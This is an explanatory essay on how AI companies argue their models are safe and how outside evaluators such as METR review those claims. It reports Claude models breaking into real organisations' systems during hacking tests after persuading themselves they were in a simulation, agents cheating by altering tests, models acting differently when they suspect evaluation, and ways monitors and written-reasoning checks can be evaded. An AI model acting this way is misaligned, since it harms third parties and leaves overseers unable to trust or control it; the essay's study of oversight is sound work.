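How much a clean test result lowers the chance of severe misalignment depends on Claim 1. Suppose that chance is p before any testing, and that a misaligned model would pass every test with probability m. If aligned models always pass, the chance of misalignment after a clean result is pm/(pm + 1 − p). With p at 10%, a clean result lowers the chance to 0.6% if m is 5%, but only to 5.3% if m is 50%. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody knows m. The first limitation Anthropic lists is that models may be better at hiding than it believes.

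The last column of the table depends on monitoring. Automated monitors check records of what models have done inside the company, mostly afterwards, and Anthropic uses sandboxes (isolated environments) and code reviews to block some actions. Anthropic reasons that a misaligned model would probably try something harmful many times, that many of the attempts would happen where monitors are watching, and that staff would notice at least one and stop the rest. If monitors have a 30% chance of catching each attempt, they have a 97% chance of catching at least one of ten attempts. That calculation assumes the attempts are independent, and if all ten exploit the same blind spot, the monitors may miss every one.

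### METR's review

METR published its response, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), on 20 October. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had claimed. Their main reason was the models' limited abilities, rather than the effectiveness of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one.

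Jurkovic and colleagues read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples withheld from the public. Those examples made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Careful readers of the public version would therefore have thought too highly of the monitoring, and could not have known it. The review was "relatively lightweight" and relied entirely on the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it.

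METR could accept Anthropic's conclusion and reject much of its argument because any one of three reasons is enough for a model not to cause a catastrophe. The model may be unable to, it may have no tendency to, or someone may stop it. Anthropic relied on all three. METR found the first fairly convincing and the other two much less so. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) accurately sums this up in a heading as METR questioning the methodology but affirming that risk is low.

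Which reason is right makes little practical difference for the models of July 2026, but a large one for later models. If Anthropic's training reliably produces well-behaved models, a more capable model trained the same way may also be safe. If the July models were safe mainly because they weren't good enough at causing harm, the case for safety weakens as models become more capable. METR's agreement about the July models is therefore poor evidence about the safety of Anthropic's next ones.

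METR had given a similar reason in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which agreed that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed little risk of sabotage, partly because their abilities were limited. The review also warned that some misaligned reasoning could go unnoticed. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a report on Claude Opus 4.6 and found that Anthropic had mostly presented its evidence clearly. Models had become far more capable by October, but METR was still relying on limits on their abilities.

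Those limits are also getting harder to confirm. Before Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model METR had previously evaluated could solve, and METR could not put an upper bound on its abilities. METR also saw it misread subtle instructions and, on an open-ended research task, focus on the wrong measures of success. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this partly on established trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic. The conclusion is reasonable, but much less secure than one based on a test the model clearly fails.

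METR also reviewed a different part of the August report. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the danger that AI speeds up AI research so much that people can't keep control of it. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

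### Incidents that nobody noticed for months

Outsiders can't see the examples that lowered METR's opinion of the monitoring, but Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a related failure. On four occasions, a Claude model gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems during a test of its hacking ability. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. The same outside partner had built all four tests, so the failures were not independent.

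Anthropic reported three of the incidents on 30 July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a batch of transcripts that contained the fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found that incident in August while gathering material for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This second search found all four incidents again and nothing else as serious.

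Anthropic had started looking for such incidents only on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The office of US Rep. Casar complained in a letter to Anthropic that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The earliest incident Anthropic had told Congress about by then was from April and had gone unnoticed for roughly three months. The January incident went unnoticed for longer, which makes the complaint stronger.

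The incidents show that serious misbehaviour could go unnoticed in Anthropic's own records for months, even when the model made no special effort to hide it. They don't show that the monitoring Anthropic relies on in its argument would miss a misaligned model, because most of that monitoring covers everyday use inside the company and the incidents happened in test environments.

Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. According to a critic quoted by Mowshowitz, the company told Congress that they were a consequence of the misconfiguration rather than "evidence of misaligned goals", and later walked this back. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, attributes them to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The two explanations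 are compatible, since a model needs both an open connection and a willingness to attack, but the first omitted the willingness, which was what mattered for the risk rating.

The August report disclosed other lapses. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the bioweapon filters were off for eleven months. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses several more lapses, including a group of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources, and training in which the models' written reasoning affected their grades. That training bears directly on Claim 1, because monitors often look for bad intentions in a model's written reasoning, and a model that gets higher marks when its reasoning looks harmless may learn to write harmless-looking reasoning. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing these lapses, since outsiders could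 hardly have discovered them.

### Zach Stein-Perlman's criticism of June 2025

METR was not the first to object that a company's safety evidence didn't support its conclusion. In June 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety practices, argued that reports on dangerous capabilities from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic mostly didn't support the companies' claims. The companies published test results and said their models were not too dangerous, but usually didn't explain how the results led to that conclusion.

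His first example was OpenAI's assessment of whether o3 could help people make biological weapons. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to give novices meaningful help with known threats, which meant they were still below its threshold for high risk. It reported results from four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. o3 did so well on one that OpenAI thought the test was becoming too easy to be useful, and it matched or substantially beat human experts on the other three. On their face, these results suggest a dangerous ability. OpenAI may have had good reasons to think otherwise, but it didn't give them or say what result would have changed its mind. A complete argument would have named something a dangerous model must be able to do and shown that o3 couldn't do it.

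Stein-Perlman also thought that companies often got poor results from their own models, and so underestimated what the models could do. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with a better setup, performance on one set rose from 5% to 100%. He still didn't think that Meta's model had dangerous hacking abilities, so in his view Meta had reached a correct conclusion with an argument that didn't support it. METR said something similar about Anthropic sixteen months later.

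Some of this has improved. Anthropic's August report sets out numbered claims, explains how each contributes to the conclusion and lists ways the argument could be wrong. Critics can now point to the step they reject, as METR did. Outsiders also see more evidence. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all shared non-public information for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of the risks from agents used inside AI companies.

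The evidence from ability tests has become weaker, though, because models now pass so many of them. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which examined the February report, found that Anthropic's models had reached the top of most of the relevant tests. The report's conclusion therefore rested mainly on the 16-person staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence.

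OpenAI no longer argues that its best model is too weak to be dangerous in cybersecurity. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that the model meets the "Critical" threshold for that field in the company's own safety framework. A company in that position has to argue that its model behaves well or that its safeguards work, which are the two parts of Anthropic's case that METR found least convincing.

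### OpenAI's scope test and Gray Swan's tracker

OpenAI did offer evidence that Astra behaves well. In response to the Hugging Face incident, it built a new test that measures how often a model goes beyond the target it has permission to attack when given a difficult or impossible hacking task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in 0%. In the launch post, OpenAI says that the usual production safeguards were off for Sol but doesn't say whether they were off for Astra. It switched them off for other hacking tests of Astra, so the comparison is probably fair.

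A fall from 48% to 0% is very unlikely to be luck unless OpenAI ran only a handful of attempts, but how reassuring the zero is depends on how many it ran. If Astra stayed within its limits in all of 100 independent attempts, the true rate of violations could still be as high as about 3%. With 1,000 attempts, it could still be as high as about 0.3%, or three violations in every thousand such tasks. Either rate would be a big improvement on Sol.

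It is harder to know how far the result extends beyond the test. OpenAI knew about the Hugging Face incident and had strong reason to train this behaviour out of its next model. The training may have taught Astra to stay within limits in general, or only in situations that resemble the incident. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, makes the general point that it is hard to tell whether a company's training just taught its models to game alignment benchmarks. Testing the model in many different situations would help, preferably ones the developer hasn't seen.

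OpenAI's post has some results of this sort, though OpenAI ran those tests too. In one test, which used computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour, Astra caused a bad outcome in 2.4% of cases, compared with 22.0% for Sol, 9.5% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 11.5% for Claude Opus 5. Astra's improvement was therefore not limited to hacking.

Gray Swan, a security startup, offered an outside comparison in early December 2026 with its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on tasks. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, cheating in 0.8% of runs, compared with 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The highest rates were 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

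Gray Swan's 0.8% neither confirms nor contradicts OpenAI's 0%, because Gray Swan tested a later version of Astra and cheating is a different fault from exceeding one's authority. An agent can cheat without leaving the folder it was told to work in, by changing a program's tests so that faulty code passes. It can also exceed its authority without cheating, by breaking into a forbidden server and completing its task there honestly. A model could be good at avoiding one of these faults and bad at avoiding the other. OpenAI's test is useful for seeing whether a company fixed a known problem, while Gray Swan's is better for comparing companies.

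Small differences between scores in the tracker deserve little weight. If the 25 scenarios count equally, a model that always cheats in one and never in the others scores 4%. So Fable's 4.1% could come from a single scenario or from occasional cheating in many, and a customer would want to know which. The gap between the leading models and the two that cheat more than half the time is far too large to come from one scenario.

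Neither test measures the catastrophic risk discussed in Anthropic's report. Cheating at the rate Gray Swan found in Fable belongs in the first row of Anthropic's table, which covers known misalignment that causes limited harm. A model that never cheats could still be dangerous if it had a harmful goal and could wait to act on it.

### Models that recognise tests

Another problem with all such tests is that the model may detect that it is being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 voiced such suspicions more often than other recent Claude models, and said that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

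Suppose a model recognises a share r of its tests, misbehaves at rate t in those, and misbehaves at rate b when it thinks the situation is real. Testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of rt + (1 − r)b. If r is 96% and the model always behaves well in tests it recognises, they will measure 2% even if it misbehaves in half the situations it thinks are real.

That is close to a worst case, and the institute's figure doesn't show that it describes Mythos 5.2. A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing that it is. If it considers this in nearly every situation, including real ones, the suspicion can't help it tell tests from real situations. It may also behave the same way whatever it believes. The 96% figure makes good behaviour in these tests weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, but the figure isn't evidence of bad behaviour.

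A model can also behave worse when it believes it is being tested. In the incidents that Anthropic disclosed, Claude had been told that the systems it attacked were simulated. According to passages of Anthropic's account quoted by the Office of Rep. Casar, Mythos 5 correctly saw that publishing a piece of software would be a real attack "if its environment were real", and then "convinced itself that it was still in a simulation". The company was real, so a model that attacks a fake company in a test might also attack a real one, even though a tester could reasonably conclude otherwise.

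Test results can therefore be too optimistic or too pessimistic, and testers can't tell which from a low rate of misbehaviour. They can try to make their scenarios more realistic, or compare the cases in which a model mentions a test with those in which it doesn't. When a model mentions a test in 96% of cases, the second method has only four cases in a hundred without a mention.

It also depends on the model writing down its suspicion that it is being tested. OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's when testers explicitly asked the models to evade monitoring, partly because Astra has more control over what it writes on simple tasks. On complex tasks, Astra still seemed to struggle to conceal the reasoning it needs. If a future model mentions tests less often than Mythos 5.2, it may be recognising fewer of them, or it may have stopped writing down its suspicions.

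## What outside evaluators may test and publish, and who pays them

METR could review Anthropic's safety case only because Anthropic shared it. Evaluators who want to run ordinary benchmarks also depend on the company's terms, as they found when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

### Testing Claude Fable 5

Fable 5 was the public version of Claude Mythos 5, with filters that kept some prompts from reaching the model. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, in the newsletter The Batch, the filters screened for questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or AI engineering. In Anthropic's own apps, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered flagged prompts, a practice called fallback. Most testers used the API, which lets other programs send prompts to a model. There, a flagged prompt produced a refusal, and testers could either count it as a failure or turn on fallback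 to send the prompt to Opus 4.8.

Testers could easily miss a fallback to another model because Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, recorded each switch in a separate log rather than in the answer. They had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work.

When Artificial Analysis tested Fable on its Intelligence Index, Opus 4.8 answered about 8% of the tasks in Fable's place. Artificial Analysis counted those answers as Fable's and published a blended score of 64.9, which put Fable first. Even if Fable had scored 20 points higher than Opus 4.8 on those tasks, its total would have risen by only 1.6 points, so blending had little effect on the score.

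Vals AI published one set of scores for Fable with fallback and another that counted every refusal as a failure. The overall score hardly changed, going from 75.14% to 74.92%, but the score on GPQA Diamond, a test of science questions, fell from 93.18%, in second place, to 55.56%, in 94th place.

These two scores show roughly how many questions each model answered. Fable answered 55.56% of the questions correctly, and Opus 4.8 answered another 37.6% correctly, which is about two-fifths of all the correct answers. The filters must therefore have blocked between 37.6% and 44.4% of the questions. Fable was right on at least 89% of the questions that weren't blocked. That rate can't be compared with another model's score on the full set, because the filters removed particular subjects and the remaining questions may be easier or harder.

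Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, dealt with this by also comparing models on only the tasks that Fable had completed without help. Fable passed 22.8% of them, about the same as GPT-5.5 (23.8%) and well above Opus 4.8 (15.8%). The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 had taken over partway, and 22.0% overall. The paper reported refusals on about 35% of tasks. If Opus 4.8 had taken over all of those and every task had counted equally, the overall rate would have been about 21.0%, so some refusals were probably handled differently.

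| Treatment of blocked prompts | Fable 5's score | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 answered them | 93.18% on GPQA Diamond | What customers get with fallback |
| They counted as failures | 55.56% on GPQA Diamond | What customers get without fallback |
| Testers left them out | 22.8% on Agents' Last Exam | Fable's own ability on tasks the filters allow |

A biologist choosing a model should look at the scores that include the blocked prompts, while a programmer can mostly ignore those scores. None of the three scores measures what the underlying model could do for someone who got around the filters, which is what a safety evaluator most needs to know. Measuring that requires access to an unfiltered version. METR had tested Mythos 5 before its release, but most evaluators had no such access. Anthropic could also adjust the filters at any time, which would make all the scores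 out of date.

The ARC Prize Foundation had a different objection, to Anthropic's requirement that all users of Fable 5 let it keep their prompts and the model's outputs for 30 days. ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests because that would have put its private tasks on Anthropic's servers. It offered to publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions. Keeping prompts can help a company investigate misuse, but a private benchmark loses much of its value once a developer holds the questions. FrontierMath had already shown how hard it is for a company to prove that it didn't train on material it could see. ARC Prize did later publish scores for Claude Fable 5.2.

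### OpenAI's advice to evaluators

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), published a few weeks before Fable 5 came out, recommends that every evaluation report state what kind of claim it tests. The claim may be about how much a model can do at its best, how well its safeguards resist attack, or how it compares with other models, and each kind needs a different setup. To measure a model's best performance, testers should use the strongest harness a capable user would reasonably use. To compare models, they should fix the tasks, scoring and budget, and use either one harness or a standard set chosen in advance.

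OpenAI also wants reports to explain whether refusals affected the results and how many answers they spoiled. To show why such checks matter, it cites METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4. METR first estimated that the model could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers discounted the tasks on which the model had exploited a flaw in the test.

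The advice is good, and some of it also helps OpenAI. The company asks evaluators to run its models at least once through its own Codex tool, and warns that a plain harness can make a model look weaker than it is. It made the same complaint about ARC-AGI-3 two months later. The playbook also says that comparisons between differently optimised setups should be labelled as such, but OpenAI didn't fully follow this advice in September, when it listed GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% beside rivals' scores from a different harness.

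### Access that a company can withdraw

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) calls an evaluation independent if the evaluators can use their own judgement and report their findings without undue influence from the developer or from whoever provides their resources. They must also be able to repeat their tests and continue them over time. The paper examines only twelve evaluation projects, all in Africa. In these projects, evaluators who designed their own tests but relied on others for computing, funding or access to models had at most partial independence. Even well-funded evaluators who depend on a company for access have a reason to avoid findings that might end it, whether or not the company makes a threat.

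AI companies have generally decided for themselves what access to give outside evaluators. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), guidance from an industry body of frontier AI companies, describes developers as choosing when to bring in outside assessors and how deeply to involve them. Under this guidance, assessors can confirm the developer's own tests, test its safety claims by other methods, or supply expertise or staff that the developer lacks. A company could call all of these third-party assessment in a launch post, but a specialist hired to help build a company's test is not an independent check on the result.

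Replicating a test can be useful even when the developer designed it. The forum notes that replication often uncovers subtle mistakes, such as a hidden bias in the scoring method. But an assessor may need a nearly identical model and the exact prompts, which are often hard to get.

Assessors who choose their own methods are more likely to find something the developer hasn't thought of. OpenAI says it has supported this kind of testing on early checkpoints since GPT-4. Among other things, outside teams tested whether GPT-5 would deceive people, whether it could plan laboratory work and how well it could carry out cyberattacks.

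In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised outside evaluators much deeper access. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* committed Anthropic to having evaluators such as METR work inside the company with access like an employee's. They would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

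SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR, and the two organisations are too close socially. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally count as having a conflict of interest.

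These are real weaknesses, and Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors was generous, because supervisors have legal powers that METR lacks. But the essay goes too far in concluding that METR can't be a meaningful check. A month later, METR publicly called Anthropic's case "far from adequate" for ruling out misalignment. An evaluator afraid of losing access would probably have chosen milder words, although METR did agree with Anthropic's overall rating.

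### Anthropic's payment of Accenture

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, not METR. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published on 18 September, says Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will attack the models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build this capacity.

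Anthropic wrote in the announcement that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation and no standard for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, although it thinks money from a shared pool or from government would be better. Neither source exists yet. Accenture also has the largest deployment of Claude Code of any Anthropic customer.

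Anthropic deserves credit for admitting the problem, but Accenture still has two reasons to avoid a damaging report, since it could lose the evaluation work and harm a product its own business relies on. In October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture as a whole is too large to depend on Anthropic, but Faculty's evaluation team could come to depend on it if Anthropic remains its main client.

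METR avoids direct payment from AI companies. In August 2026 it reported raising commitments of about $71 million in six months, which shows that donors can fund evaluation on a large scale. Adan and colleagues count grants as resources that evaluators control, but free credits from a model's provider as only partly under their control, because the provider can withdraw them. By that standard, METR's budget is independent, but its access to models is only partly independent.

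### The dispute over publication

Amodei had also said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported on 13 October, citing two people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had privately sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish.

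Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic replied that this didn't describe all of its work, and that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and what to publish. It keeps a right to review and approve reports from new firms while those firms learn how its models work. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports. It usually removes confidential details, and evaluators can say when it has made large cuts.

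The sources were anonymous, and a company's opening position in a negotiation may not be its final one. But Anthropic's reply confirms part of the story. If its rule for new firms applies to Accenture, Anthropic is both paying an evaluator and approving the evaluator's reports.

#### Why the companies want some control

According to Reuters, the companies worry mainly that embedded evaluators could take trade secrets to a rival. They have discussed having employees watch the evaluators work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The concern is reasonable, because few organisations can do this work and the same ones evaluate competing companies. METR has since made agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI.

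Security is another reason for restrictions on evaluators. A detailed account of how a tester got a model to help with a cyberattack could help other people repeat it. Participants in a discussion summarised by UK AISI noted this tension between being open about methods and limiting the spread of dangerous abilities, but did not settle what evaluators should share. Evaluators can also be hacked. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, attackers systematically probed METR's public systems. METR believes nothing sensitive was taken, but embedded evaluators will hold far more valuable information than a key to public models.

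These reasons justify some redactions. But a person with knowledge of past dealings with the companies told Reuters that the information a company considers crucial to protect can overlap with the information an evaluator needs to judge the risk. One example is how fast AI is accelerating a company's own research. The public needs to know how fast this is happening at Anthropic, whose rivals would like to know its methods.

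### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

On 15 October, two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had begun working inside the company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they received company equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasises that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

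| | Anthropic's terms for METR | OpenAI's terms for four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Like an employee's, for six METR staff | Embedded, within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Redaction | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Delay | None reported | OpenAI can request a delay |
| Disclosure of redactions | METR can say that Anthropic made them and whether its findings depended on them | Evaluators can report large cuts, according to OpenAI's reply to Reuters |

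Anthropic's terms give one evaluator a broad view of the company. OpenAI's divide the work among four, which would make it harder for OpenAI to discredit or drop an inconvenient assessor quietly, but each may see only part of the evidence. The possible delay matters because models are replaced so quickly that a report published three months late may describe one that few people still use. How serious this problem is depends largely on whether assessors can refuse a request for delay.

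METR's heavily redacted November assessment of AI-assisted research at Anthropic was an early test of what "narrow" means. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, and it added a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

The redactions covered a large share of the evidence, though they may have been narrow in subject. METR wrote that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on points where another expert might have disagreed.

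Still, the right to disclose redactions is valuable, because without it readers of the November assessment wouldn't have known how much was missing. In the companion review of Anthropic's risk report, METR stated that it had described every redaction important to its conclusions. When Anthropic published its report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR also read the unredacted original and assessed, among other things, how much Anthropic had removed and whether its stated reasons were sound. Such a review lets outsiders know whether the company is hiding something embarrassing, without revealing the missing text.

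The new terms improve on those METR had earlier for its *Frontier Risk Report*. For that report, four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to the models' unedited reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

### Who chooses the evaluator

In all of these agreements, the AI company chose the evaluator. Experts told Reuters that this threatens independence even if the evaluator can publish freely. A company could still avoid harsh findings by hiring a more lenient evaluator.

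The choice is also political. Curi reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about catastrophic risks from AI. Those critics fear that evaluators will exaggerate the danger, while SE Gyges fears that friends of Anthropic's staff will play it down. Both could be right about different people in the same organisation. Using several evaluators with different funders and backgrounds would help more than searching for one that nobody distrusts.

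Letting the government choose the evaluators, or do the testing itself, would take the decision away from the companies but wouldn't guarantee independence. The US government's testing centre is an independent division of the Commerce Department. According to a November Associated Press report, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (PBS News, 2026), officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about political influence.

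More than 100 experts responded to the companies' promises with an open letter in September, before any detailed terms were public. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reports that the signers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, set conditions for embedding evaluators inside the two companies. The letter was well timed because the companies had made their promises publicly but had not yet settled what evaluators could see or publish. By November, both had agreed to deeper access than most evaluators had ever had, but they still chose the evaluators and kept the power to redact.

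### Do companies act on the findings?

Access and freedom to publish are of limited use if companies ignore the results. In November 2026 the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examined 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. The researchers classified 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard under the companies' own published frameworks.

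Of the 211 findings, 179 met the study's criteria for a significant risk. The researchers found no adequate public response from the company for 154 of those, or 86%. Governments and other policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case led to binding action.

The 86% is the share of warnings for which the study recorded no response, not the share that companies ignored. To count as a response, a company's action had to be specific and proportionate, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and the company had to document it publicly and explicitly credit the outside finding. If a company fixed the problem and said nothing, the study recorded no response. Companies may keep quiet to avoid drawing attention to a weakness, or because they had already found it themselves. They had also had little time to respond publicly to reports from the summer of 2026.

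So the true share of ignored findings is probably below 86%, perhaps far below, but the study doesn't show by how much. The study is better evidence that outsiders can't find out whether a problem has been fixed. Companies could change that with little effort by replying publicly to each serious finding, explaining whether they accept it, what they have done and whether the evaluator has checked the fix. Software makers already do something similar when they publish security advisories and credit the people who reported the flaws.

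### A proposal for frontier AI audits

Formal replies are one part of a much larger proposal in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which calls for outside auditors to verify companies' claims about safety and security, using secure access to non-public information. The auditors would examine whole companies, including models used only internally, rather than just the products on sale. They would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, the theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

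The paper's most useful idea is a scale of four AI Assurance Levels, which would show how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What it involves | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heavier reliance on information from the company, and a focus on particular systems | The best current practice, and the recommended baseline for all frontier AI |
| 2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader view of company-level risks | Recommended soon for the most advanced companies |
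| 3 | Still fewer assumptions taken on trust | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

With such a scale, readers could tell that METR's "relatively lightweight" review of Anthropic's misalignment section deserves less confidence than a long embedded investigation. Companies can currently describe both as independent review. The fourth level also shows how much the current system still relies on trust, since even an evaluator with an employee's access can't be sure that a company isn't successfully deceiving it.

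Brundage and colleagues also address several problems that Fable 5 and the publication dispute exposed. An audit's conclusion would expire when an important assumption stopped being true, for example because the company had changed the model. Companies could correct factual errors but not influence conclusions. The public might see a redacted report, while the company's board, executives and in some cases a regulator received the full one. That would be a clear improvement on the present arrangement, in which the evaluators are the main outsiders who know what Anthropic redacted.

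To protect auditors' independence, the proposal would require them to disclose financial relationships and to wait before moving between audit work and industry. Standard terms would stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor. The paper also calls for work on payment models that would make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

Many of its contributors work for organisations that could carry out or benefit from such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. One of them, Stephen Casper, also co-wrote the Belfer Center's study. Their argument could still be right, but their interest in the outcome is a good reason to support another of their proposals, a body that could revoke bad auditors' accreditation.

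### The comparison with financial auditors

Supporters of AI audits often point to accounting, where companies pay their own auditors and investors still rely on the results. If this works in finance, Anthropic's payments to Accenture may not be such a problem.

The accounting system has failed badly, though, and its present rules are partly a response to that. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron while earning large consulting fees from it. After Enron collapsed in 2001, US lawmakers barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and made a committee of each company's independent directors responsible for hiring its auditor. They also created a board to inspect audit firms, and the accreditation body that Brundage and colleagues want is modeled on that board.

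AI evaluation has few of these protections. A public company must have its accounts audited, so it can replace a strict auditor but can't go without one. Outside reviews of AI companies are still mostly voluntary. Investors can sometimes sue financial auditors for a careless audit, and those auditors work to detailed standards. Anthropic says embedded evaluators have no agreed standards. A large accounting firm has thousands of clients and can afford to lose one, whereas an evaluator of frontier AI has only a handful of possible clients.

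Financial auditors publish an opinion and keep most of the supporting evidence confidential. Investors accept this because they know roughly what an auditor must check before signing. METR similarly published its conclusions without much of the evidence behind them, so the two fields are more alike in what they publish than critics of redaction suggest. But nobody has yet defined what an AI evaluator must check before agreeing that a risk is low. Better standards would therefore make redacted reports more useful, even if companies never revealed more.

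Bank regulation suggests that who pays evaluators may matter less than who can end the relationship. The main US regulator of national banks gets most of its budget from bank fees, but a bank can't dismiss the examiners in its offices or approve their findings, and the regulator can order it to fix what they find. The six METR employees examining Anthropic also have desks inside the company and more technical access than most outsiders, but they can't order it to change anything.

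## When a misleading claim about AI breaks the law

Regulators and courts can sometimes make an AI company withdraw a misleading claim, which evaluators can't do. In the United States, their power to act depends on who heard the claim and what it was about. Consumer law protects customers, securities law protects investors, and some new state laws cover statements about catastrophic risk.

### What makes a claim deceptive

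The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a federal ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. In a policy statement, the FTC (1983) explained that a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably about something likely to affect what they buy or how they use it. The FTC doesn't have to show that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone was misled.

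If reasonable customers could understand a claim in two ways and one of them is false, the company is liable for the false one. Fine print may not help, because many people read only the headline. But a company isn't responsible for every misreading. The FTC's example is a customer who thinks all Danish pastry comes from Denmark.

A customer reading Google's launch chart could easily have thought that the scores for Gemini Ultra and GPT-4 came from the same procedure. The FTC judges a claim aimed at specialists by what specialists would understand, so Google could have argued that the chart was for developers. That defence would be weaker because the general public also read the launch post.

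The misleading point also has to matter to customers. The FTC presumes that explicit claims matter, and it usually presumes the same of claims about a product's safety, cost or effectiveness. OpenAI would have a fairly good defence for comparing GPT-6 Astra with an older model on a different harness. Astra was still far ahead when both models used the same harness, so the mismatch would have changed few customers' choices.

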